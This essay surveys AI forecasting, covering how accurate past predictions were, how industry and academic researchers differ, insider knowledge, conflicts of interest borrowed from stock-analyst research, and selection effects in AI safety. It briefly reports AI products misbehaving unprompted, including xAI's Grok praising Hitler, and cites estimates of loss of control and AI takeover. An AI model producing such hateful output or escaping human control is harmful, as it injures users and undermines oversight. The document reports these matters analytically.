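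The few resolved forecasts about harm aren't consistently alarmist. Kokotajlo overestimated AI propaganda, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern but underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons. "AI 2027" may have been too optimistic about one danger. It predicted that AI products in 2025 would no longer misbehave, unprompted, as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. The project lists the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample, though users had provoked some of the posts.

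None of these comes close to testing forecasts about extinction, and forecasters' accuracy in the XPT had little connection with their views on long-term risk. In January Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems during 2026. If this doesn't happen, the result will favour someone who said 0% over her by only 1.005 to 1. At that rate, the evidence would favour the other person by even 2 to 1 only after nearly 140 uneventful years.

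The reviewer at Second Thoughts also said that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect slower, messier progress make fairly similar predictions about the period before very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be evidence before then, but that people would have to interpret it carefully and it might not persuade anyone.

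## Do industry and academic AI researchers forecast differently?

The best survey evidence so far shows almost no difference between the forecasts of AI researchers at companies and those at universities, though it includes very few people from the companies that train the most capable models. The two groups often have similar training and read the same papers, but people at companies may see a new model months before anyone else, which could affect their forecasts.

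### The LEAP comparison

LEAP's original experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups' forecasts in the first three surveys and found that the differences were small. When they compared every pair of groups on every forecast with a clear link to AI progress, only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant.

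Chance alone should produce about 20 significant results out of 408. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of getting 32 or more would be about 1%. But the same people answered many of the questions, so a few unusual panelists could produce several significant results at once. The excess is therefore only weak evidence that the groups differ at all.

Only one of the six pairs, computer scientists and industry, comes close to comparing universities with companies. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, and the rest included researchers at non-academic institutions. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia.

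Because there are so few of them, a study could miss even a large difference between their views and everyone else's. Suppose those 20 people gave an event a 90% chance on average, while the other industry members and the computer scientists gave it 60%. The industry average would be 68%, only 8 points above the computer scientists'. On the question about the Millennium Prize problems, the standard deviation of the experts' answers was probably about 30 points. With that much spread and 76 people in each group, the gap would have to be about 14 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the 20 directly with the computer scientists would work better, but the gap would still have to be about 21 points.

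The LEAP result is better evidence about the industry as a whole. Lab leaders' public predictions were much more aggressive than the panel's, but the typical industry panelist seems to have agreed with the professors and economists. Experts disagreed a lot with one another, but little of that disagreement was between the groups, so knowing that someone works in the AI industry doesn't help much in guessing what they expect.

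Larger surveys often combine industry and academic researchers. The 2023 expert survey polled people who publish at leading AI conferences, many of whom work for companies. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but a combined median can't show whether the two groups agree.

### Expectations of harm

LEAP's first three surveys covered AI's capabilities, its use in science, and its adoption and social impact. The team left questions about AI safety and harms for later surveys. Industry and academic researchers could agree in these first surveys about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

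Surveys of attitudes have mostly highlighted the gap between experts and the public. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told Wiblin that the public is increasingly apprehensive about AI, while experts are far more optimistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes wide gaps between the two groups on employment, the economy and healthcare. These findings don't show whether academic and industry researchers disagree with each other. They are also a poor guide to beliefs about catastrophe, because someone can expect AI to improve healthcare enormously and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

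### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own employees and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups had very different expectations for 2030. The groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026).

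| Belief | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (US figure is for people who use AI at work) | 59% | 26% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 (US figure is for workers) | 75% | 28% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 (US figure is for workers) | over 50% | 5% |
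| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The staff figures come from an internal poll of 1,334 people in all departments, not only AI researchers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an online panel and weighted the results to match the population. Between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Leaving them out can't explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. Even if 21% answered "don't know" to that question, counting all of them as "yes" would raise the public's figure only to about 52%.

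Some of the other gaps are harder to interpret because the groups do different work. Many Americans drive, cook or care for patients, while a software company's staff mostly work at computers. An engineer and a nurse with identical views about AI should therefore give very different answers about their own work hours. The reported time savings may also be wrong, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

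The growth figures need even more caution, because nobody in the survey forecast 17.1% or 5.4%. Sacher and colleagues calculated them by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. Differences in beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Even the 5.4% based on ordinary Americans' views is higher than the 3.3% that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected in the late 2020s with rapid AI progress. The model's assumptions therefore probably account for much of the staff's 17.1% too.

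Anthropic's employees see an unusual amount of AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company also produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as the use of agents spread. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

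Other workplaces may later have the same experience, or AI may be unusually useful to a company that builds it and has organised its work around it. The survey compares staff with the public, but experts elsewhere also expect faster progress than the public does. Measuring how much difference working at Anthropic makes would require asking university researchers the same questions.

It will also be hard to say who was right about a Nobel-level discovery. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three months after the poll, arguably qualified, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize and a mathematician guided the early work.

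### What insiders know

Some frontier lab employees know how an unreleased model performs, when the company plans its next large training run and how much computing power that run will use, but their colleagues may know none of this. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes Anthropic, his former employer, as now having "many silos and secrets". An insider at one company may also know very little about its rivals' unreleased models, which matter just as much when forecasting the best score anyone will reach.

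The clearest case of valuable private information is the forecaster who declined to answer the XPT's MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score. Once he expected OpenAI to publish that score, he could expect the record to be at least that high from then on. GPT-4 still held the record when Steinhardt's MMLU question closed in June 2023, so someone who knew its score in 2022 could have given almost exactly the right answer. Hypermind's forecasters had thought a score that high was nearly impossible.

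When he explained this publicly, one reader replied that prediction markets should encourage people to use inside information because it makes forecasts more accurate. Another objected that OpenAI's employees and testers had promised to keep its secrets. Both have a point. This is a problem for researchers because, if the best-informed insiders stay out of a study, the lab employees who do take part may know little more than academics.

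Insiders can also see early signs of a model's strength. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan writes that labs rarely share this measure and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. But it doesn't cover the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so insiders who have seen the figure must still partly guess how strong the finished model will be.

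Anthropic's charts included three models from August, September and November 2026 that the public could not use. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. An outsider who forecast early 2027 benchmark scores on 3 December lacked this information, which was public by the next day.

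### The size of a training run

Computing budgets can stay secret much longer than test scores. When Kaplan's article came out, Anthropic said that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power its models needed. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations each, including models that had advanced the frontier. Some had been public for months, so people could measure their performance but still had a poor idea of how much computing power it took to train them.

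The next day, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, revised his figures in reply to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could supply. He now guessed that it had used half as many chips, and suspected that it had used more precise arithmetic, which those chips perform at half the speed. Together these changes imply about a quarter as many operations. He noted that McCandlish's claim covered only "most" models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

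An error like this doesn't harm forecasts that simply extend the trend in benchmark scores, but it matters when the trend changes. Suppose that over two years AI improved as much as it would have with 36 times as much computing power and no change in methods. An outsider thinks developers used 12 times as much computing power, which leaves a factor of three for better methods. An insider knows they used only three times as much, so better methods must have been worth a factor of 12.

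If both trends continue, both forecasters should expect another sixfold gain each year. But if a chip shortage stops developers from using more computing power, leaving only gains from better methods, the outsider should expect a gain of about 1.7 times a year (the square root of 3) and the insider about 3.5 times (the square root of 12). The two could make identical forecasts for years before their different beliefs about computing power affected their accuracy.

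### How long does the advantage last?

Knowing how an unreleased model performs helps most with forecasts of the next few months. Suppose insiders see results four months before everyone else, and that forecasting errors grow with the square root of time, as they do for a random walk. When both forecast two months ahead, the outsider is effectively forecasting six months ahead, so the outsider's typical error is 73% larger than the insider's. The outsider's error is 15% larger for a forecast one year ahead, and only 3% larger for five years ahead.

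Real progress doesn't follow a random walk, and four months is a rough guess based on the gap between Anthropic's August model and the December charts. But under most reasonable assumptions, early access to a test result should help a lot in predicting next month's record and hardly at all in predicting the world in 2040. Knowing why models are improving should stay useful for longer, as the computing example suggests.

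The advantage will also shrink if companies publish more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses in November 2026, about two weeks before Kaplan released Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. Outsiders would then have better evidence, though they would still depend partly on the companies to decide what to measure and when to publish.

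### What academics may see better

University researchers can test models from many companies and publish unflattering results, while a company's employees may find it harder to publish such results about their own employer. Many university researchers also work with hospitals, schools or other organisations that weren't built around AI, so they may know better how a model performs for people who have little time to learn to use it. This should help them more in forecasting adoption than in forecasting benchmark scores.

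There is little evidence that working at a university makes AI researchers' forecasts more accurate. Steinhardt, an academic, forecast benchmark scores quite well from public information, but he had spent an unusual amount of time studying both the benchmarks and other people's forecasting mistakes. The machine learning experts who wrongly expected AI to speed up the programmers in METR's study came from universities as well as frontier labs.

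### Agreement inside a company

If 91% of a company's staff agree, this does not amount to more than a thousand separate opinions, because colleagues talk to one another and hear the same arguments from their managers. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads his staff through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks. According to the Post, his output has "established a constellation of beliefs" at the company.

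Even a little shared error can make a large group much less informative. If the errors in any two employees' forecasts have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,334 forecasts is about as good as averaging ten independent ones, because 1,334/(1 + 1,333 × 0.1) is about 10. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about as good as averaging three.

Agreement among employees can reflect real evidence rather than shared error, for example if they have all watched the same model do something impressive. Anthropic could investigate this by comparing the forecasts of employees who have used unreleased models with those of employees who haven't. If the forecasts are the same, early access probably isn't the main reason for the employees' optimism. Academics are also prone to shared error to some extent, since they read the same papers and may be slow to question their field's assumptions.

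### Nobody has kept score

No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of frontier lab staff and academics on the same resolved questions. The XPT compared superforecasters with domain experts, but didn't compare experts at companies with those at universities. LEAP's team plans to compare the accuracy of its expert groups as questions resolve, but its 20 panelists from leading companies are too few for a precise answer. Their accuracy would have to differ from that of 76 computer scientists by about 0.7 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection, and that is almost four times the largest gap between groups in the XPT.

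A better study would recruit a few hundred people from several labs and a similar number of academics, and record who had seen unreleased results. The organisers would need to protect the labs' secrets, because an employee who gives a surprising result a 95% chance may reveal what she knows. They could keep everyone's forecasts sealed until the questions resolve. Nobody could use the forecasts before then, but they would show whether seeing the models early makes people better at predicting them, and how far ahead any advantage extends.

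## Do financial and career interests bias forecasts about AI?

Most people who forecast AI professionally would gain if others believed certain forecasts. The employees whom Anthropic polled are an obvious example. In June 2026 the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). But it is much easier to find an interest than to show that it has changed a forecast. The best measurements of this effect come from the stock market.

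### What each group stands to gain

| Group | Interests | How these could bias forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders and staff | Shares, fundraising, sales, and rules that suit their company | Towards fast progress; the effect on forecasts of danger could go either way |
| Academics | Grants, prestige, and positions they have defended in print | Towards the importance of their own field and whatever they said before |
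| AI safety organisations | Donations, influence, and belief in their mission | Towards AI that arrives sooner and is more dangerous |
| Forecasting firms | Clients and a reputation for accuracy | Towards cautious forecasts, and towards studies in which forecasters beat experts |

The last column is a rough guess. Academics might gain from slow progress if they have a grant to study the limits of language models, or from fast progress if they build on those models. A safety organisation that predicts a disaster by 2027 may lose donors in 2028 if none has happened, so it has a reason to be careful. Forecasting firms sell accurate forecasts, so their financial interest may even improve their work.

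An interest can also affect a forecast in different ways, or not at all. Suppose a lab executive privately expects AGI in 2035 but tells investors 2029. She is being insincere, and anyone who read her private notes could tell. A colleague sincerely expects AGI in 2029, but only because he hopes for it and has looked much harder for flaws in the arguments for 2035. Reading his notes wouldn't reveal this bias. A third executive owns just as many shares but expects 2035 and says so.

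Mehran and Stulz (2006), in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions*, define a conflict of interest by the possible gain alone, so all three executives have one. They point out that concern for reputation can keep a conflict from doing harm, and that customers who know about the conflict can allow for it.

### Stock analysts who rate their employers' clients

Brokerage analysts forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares to investors. Some work for banks that earn large fees from the same companies, for example by underwriting their first sale of shares to the public. The bank could lose a client if an analyst publishes a negative report.

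In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. US rules kept underwriters' analysts from commenting on a company's value for the first 25 days after the offering. In the following month, analysts at the lead underwriter issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other brokerages.

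This alone doesn't show bias, since underwriters inspect a company closely before selling its shares, and their analysts might recommend it because they know more. If so, their recommendations should have moved prices more and done better afterwards. But prices rose 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended a company and 4.4% when another analyst did. Over the two years from the first sale, the underwriters' choices did worse than other analysts' choices by more than 50 percentage points. Some of that gap must have opened before the recommendations, because underwriters tended to recommend shares that had just been falling, while other analysts recommended shares that had been rising.

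Michaely and Womack also compared each brokerage's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of 14 brokerages, the other companies did better on average. A result at least this one-sided would happen less than 1% of the time if being a client made no difference, so the underwriters' analysts weren't simply worse at their jobs. Their praise may still have been sincere, because a company might choose a bank whose analyst already admires it.

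Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, looked at what the analysts' careers rewarded. They followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000, and treated a move to a more prestigious brokerage as a promotion. Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were 62% more likely to move down. At a given level of accuracy, analysts who were usually more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. (These are relative changes. If 2% of analysts moved up in a typical year, 3.8% of the optimists would.)

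When analysts covered their own employer's clients, accuracy did less to protect them from a move down, and optimism did more to protect them. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s than in the previous decade. Rewards like these can bias a profession without any dishonesty, because if banks promote the most optimistic analysts, the most prominent ones will be optimists who may believe what they write.

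Career interests can push forecasts toward pessimism as well as optimism. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports that analysts made a relatively optimistic first forecast of the year for a bank that might later employ them, and a relatively pessimistic last one, which would be easier for the bank to beat. They didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts also bias forecasts to please managers who can give them private information, even when their own employer has no banking business. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, counted the pressure to win future clients as a conflict of interest, along with the pressure to keep current ones.

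Some researchers have found less harm. Michaely and Womack cite a 1995 study in which underwriters' analysts were more optimistic than others but forecast earnings just as accurately. Mehran and Stulz found no consensus that conflicts from investment banking had systematically hurt banks' customers. Spindler (2006) even argued in *Conflict or Credibility* that conflicted research helped investors, because it let banks pass on good news that companies avoided stating themselves for fear of lawsuits.

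Lab leaders have a more direct interest than these analysts, since they forecast the success of their own products. Their forecasts are also harder to check and correct, because companies report earnings every quarter but nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI. On the other hand, the analysts mostly gained by praising companies, while a lab leader who warns of disaster may attract both investors and regulators. The finance studies make it likely that interests bias some AI forecasts, but they can't show how large the bias is.

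Researchers could measure this bias by adapting Michaely and Womack's second comparison, asking staff at several labs to forecast benchmark scores for their own company's next model and for its rivals' next models. If staff overestimated only their own company's models, ignorance of AI in general couldn't explain it.

### How lab leaders' predictions turned out

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He then added, more tentatively, that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). A photo caption in Fortune (2025) reported the second prediction without the "may".

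Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and the most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI had written about half of the lines being added to the company's codebase. The share was about 90% on some teams, and closer to 90% across the company if small scripts that were run only once were included. Amodei had said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he replied that it was true on many teams.

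In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). The company's own measurement, reported in *When AI builds itself*, was lower, with Claude writing more than 80% of the lines added in May 2026. That figure is conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other software.

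So by the usual measure, Amodei's prediction was too early even for Anthropic. But Claude's share of the code had been in the low single digits before February 2025. By May 2026, someone who dismissed the prediction as marketing and expected AI to write 10% of the code would have been much further off than Amodei.

Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's words as giving a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and judged that the failed prediction favoured its own more sceptical view by slightly more than 2 to 1. This is weak evidence about who forecasts better. Redwood was more concerned that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the error. Redwood is hardly sceptical about AI in general, since it puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 20% in the same article.

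AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks the code prediction as a miss. It gives the same grade to two other predictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Musk was clearly wrong. Altman's prediction is harder to grade, because programmers did start handing whole tasks to AI agents in 2025, and "join the workforce" could mean that or something much bigger.

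By September 2026 the site had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only one had come true. But it chooses the "loudest" public predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so 20% is a poor estimate of how often lab leaders are right. Two of the five didn't come from lab leaders. One was the only success, a bet by the safety specialist Eliezer Yudkowsky on an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The other, a miss, was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

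Lab leaders have also made correct forecasts. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI models to bring in billions of dollars within five years. The models did, although people tend to remember their successful predictions better than their other ones. He was also 70–80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. The Riemann hypothesis was proved only 20 months later, so he may have been slightly too cautious about mathematics. The rest of that prediction is still open.

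Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This forecast will be easier to score than a statement about what "may" happen, though people could still argue about what "fully" means.

Forecasters with no obvious stake in the labs usually expected too little progress on benchmarks, while the lab leaders Amodei and Musk, in their best-known errors, expected too much too soon. A reader who ignored the lab leaders completely would have lost some useful information.

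### How much to discount an interested claim

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's next model will be a major advance. An independent tester announces a major advance 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. Out of 100 such models, the tester would correctly announce 16 of the 20 major advances and wrongly announce 16 of the other 80. Half of the announcements would be correct, so hearing one should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 50%.

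The company's chief executive announces a major advance 95% of the time when there is one and 80% of the time when there isn't. If there is an advance in 20 of 100 cases, he makes 19 correct announcements and 64 false ones. An announcement should therefore barely change the reader's mind, since it raises the probability of an advance from 20% to only about 23% (19/83). It would be just as uninformative if he sincerely believed it every time.

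The executive's silence, however, is as informative as the tester's. He would say nothing about 1 of the 20 major advances and 16 of the other 80 models, so if he says nothing, the reader's belief that a model is a major advance should fall to 1/17, or about 6%. The tester would say nothing about 4 major advances and 64 other models, which also gives about 6%. If an executive admits that a new model is disappointing, the reader can take that as seriously as the same verdict from someone with no stake in it.

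Nobody knows these percentages. Outsiders can count an executive's announcements, but they often can't tell what he would have announced if the model had been worse. A cruder approach is to correct for past errors. Amodei's middle estimate for AI to write 90% of code was about four and a half months, and Redwood Research expected it to take nine to fifteen months. A reader might double or triple the waiting time in Amodei's next forecast, but one prediction is far too little evidence to set that factor reliably.

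People don't need to discount a claim for the speaker's interests when they can check it themselves. Anthropic gained a lot of prestige from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that is no reason to doubt the proof, because anyone with a suitable computer can verify it.

### The case against deferring to insiders

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that journalists and the public trust industry insiders too much. Until that autumn, the industry had mostly believed that making models larger would keep improving them for the foreseeable future. Then three news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models, and many insiders quickly changed their story.

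One of them was Ilya Sutskever, probably the best-known advocate of larger models. He had left OpenAI and now ran a start-up with much less money than the big labs. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that he might be talking about the limits of scale because he needed investors to believe that a smaller company could compete. They also argued that insiders have only a small advantage, because universities have plenty of technical expertise too and inside knowledge puts people only a few months ahead.

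Those months can be valuable. Days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced o3, whose FrontierMath score was far above the previous record. Some of OpenAI's staff must have known that progress hadn't stalled while outsiders were still debating whether it had. But everyone else found out almost immediately, which fits the claim that insiders' lead is short.

The critics have interests as well. *AI hype*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their June 2024 essay arguing that scaling would run out, so the insiders' change of story supported a position they had already taken in public. They also have a book to sell. These interests don't prove that they were biased, and the same standard should apply to Sutskever.

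### The "regulatory capture" charge

Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and made proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) list the main proposals in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*: risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next. The government could also block training or releases.

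David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs, but the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, a $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for one with $20 million.

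Some supporters of regulation share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks rules are necessary but doesn't want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and that it boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

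According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. This weakens the charge, though such rules could still burden a company about to catch up with Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and modify. In a post on X, Amodei objected that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

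Warning about AI can also go against a company's interests. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that holding back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, had "real commercial consequences". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability for politicians there. An action that hurts the company is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because someone who didn't believe the warning would be less likely to act on it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay had other causes, and a reputation for caution may attract customers.

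Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks challenged the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. Anthropic's answer, in *When AI builds itself*, is that a pause by one lab would mainly change which company was ahead. This may well be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI.

Even if the law would benefit Anthropic, Amodei's forecasts could still be right. A company can describe a danger accurately and then propose the remedy that suits it best. Amodei was also working on AI risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, so his concern can't have started with the company's interests, though they may have influenced it since. The same reasoning applies to his opponents. Sacks advises a president who opposes new rules, but he could also be right that fear of AI was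 "becoming a panic", as he told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

### Ways to find out

To test whether a lab's staff give sincere forecasts, researchers could randomly assign half of them to answer under their own names and half to answer anonymously. If the anonymous group expected slower progress, some of the named forecasters were probably saying what their employer wanted to hear. Matching answers would not rule out bias, because both groups could sincerely hold the same biased view.

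An overestimate of AI's benefits may have nothing to do with money. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent believed that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. But the programmers in METR's first trial also overestimated AI's benefits, and they didn't work for an AI company. A more direct test would compare employees who own many shares with those who own few, although long-serving staff probably own more shares and also know more about the company's models.

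Former employees no longer depend on the lab for a salary, so they may speak more freely. But they may still own its shares, work for a rival or have left because they disagreed with their colleagues. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and set off new calls for AI regulation, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Outsiders can rarely settle such arguments about motives. Former and current staff are most useful when they report facts that someone else can confirm. For example, after Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest models were unsafe to release, Amodei confirmed some of the reporting in his essay.

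Disclosure rules have had mixed results in finance. Mehran and Stulz note that an analyst's report may describe conflicts of interest in detail, but a journalist's 30-second summary leaves them out. In 2003, US regulators made ten large financial institutions pay more than $1.4 billion and change their practices to limit the influence of these conflicts on research. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports that analysts favoured possible future employers more strongly after this settlement. Limiting the conflicts it covered may have made career interests a more important source of bias.

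Anthropic's share sale could have a similar effect. If Spindler is right that fear of lawsuits keeps companies from stating good news directly, the company's official forecasts may become more cautious while its executives remain optimistic in interviews. Redwood Research already trusts precise figures in the documents Anthropic publishes with new models much more than Amodei's offhand remarks, because Anthropic has more safeguards against errors in those documents.

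Labs could use the same documents to publish forecasts for the next three to twelve months, with a probability for each and an exact definition of what they will measure. Readers can learn from a list of an executive's shareholdings that they may need to discount his forecasts, but they would need a few years of results from these short-term forecasts to work out by how much.

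## Does the choice to enter AI research or AI safety skew a field's forecasts?

A group's forecasts can be skewed even when its members have no money or reputation at stake, because people choose their work partly based on what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to spend her career trying to prevent it than someone who finds the idea silly. So when a survey finds that AI safety specialists are worried, part of the reason may be a selection effect, meaning that worried people were more likely to take those jobs.

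### How a field can drift from the evidence

Suppose that everyone has the same evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that their estimates differ only because of temperament and luck. Suppose also that the log-odds of each estimate *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are normally distributed with a mean of −3.89, which corresponds to a probability of 2%, and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of people would then give an estimate between 0.7% and 5%.

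If the most worried tenth enter AI safety, everyone in that field gives at least 7%. Their average log-odds are 1.75 standard deviations above the centre, at −2.14, which corresponds to about 11%. This is more than five times the typical person's estimate, though the field's members have no extra evidence. If the least worried tenth go into capabilities research, which tries to make AI more powerful, their average corresponds to 0.35%, so the two fields' estimates differ by a factor of about 30.

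Real careers also depend on ability, friends and job offers. If worry correlates at only 0.3 with whatever decides who enters the field, the safety field's average falls to 3.3%. But AI safety is a tiny field, and the most worried hundredth of people would average 23%. Opinions may also vary more than in this example. With a standard deviation of 2, the most worried tenth would average 41%. Selection could therefore explain almost any gap between two fields, so there is good reason to measure it before accepting it as the explanation.

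Selection can continue after people enter a field, and it can shift the average forecast without anyone changing their mind. Specialists who stop worrying may leave, organisers may invite people they know from their public warnings, and the most worried may be the keenest to answer surveys. If only the more worried half of the safety field in the example answers a survey, the average rises from 11% to 14%. If a journalist then quotes only the most worried tenth of those who answered, the average quoted will be 27%. Resignations at an AI company can have the opposite effect, because if the employees who most fear its models leave, the remaining staff will be less worried on average.

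Someone who expects AGI soon has a reason to join AI research to build it, or AI safety to make it safe. This selection should make both fields' forecasts earlier, even though it makes the fields disagree more about how dangerous AI is. So when lab staff and safety specialists agree that AGI is close, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Optimism about dates

The oldest evidence, a comparison of predicted dates, means little now because its expert and non-expert labels came from the misread spreadsheet column described earlier. Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of their 95 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. About 34% of the predictions labelled expert and 39% of those labelled non-expert were for human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. Had the labels been right, this similarity would have been some evidence that optimists weren't especially likely to become experts.

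The research group AI Impacts instead grouped the predictions made since 2000 according to the forecaster's field. The median dates below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Number of predictions | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

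Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers. People who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it. AGI researchers may also have underestimated how long their own project would take, as people often do. Or their work may have helped them see something that others had missed. Grace found it hard to imagine that the first explanation, selection, played no part, but all three fitted the data about equally well.

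AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that the bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups, and that most of it should be in the smaller, more selected group. The worked example fits this, with the safety field 1.75 standard deviations above the centre and everyone else only 0.2 below it. But the bias could be larger than the gap if working on AGI makes people more cautious, because they might have entered the field expecting AGI even sooner than they later said.

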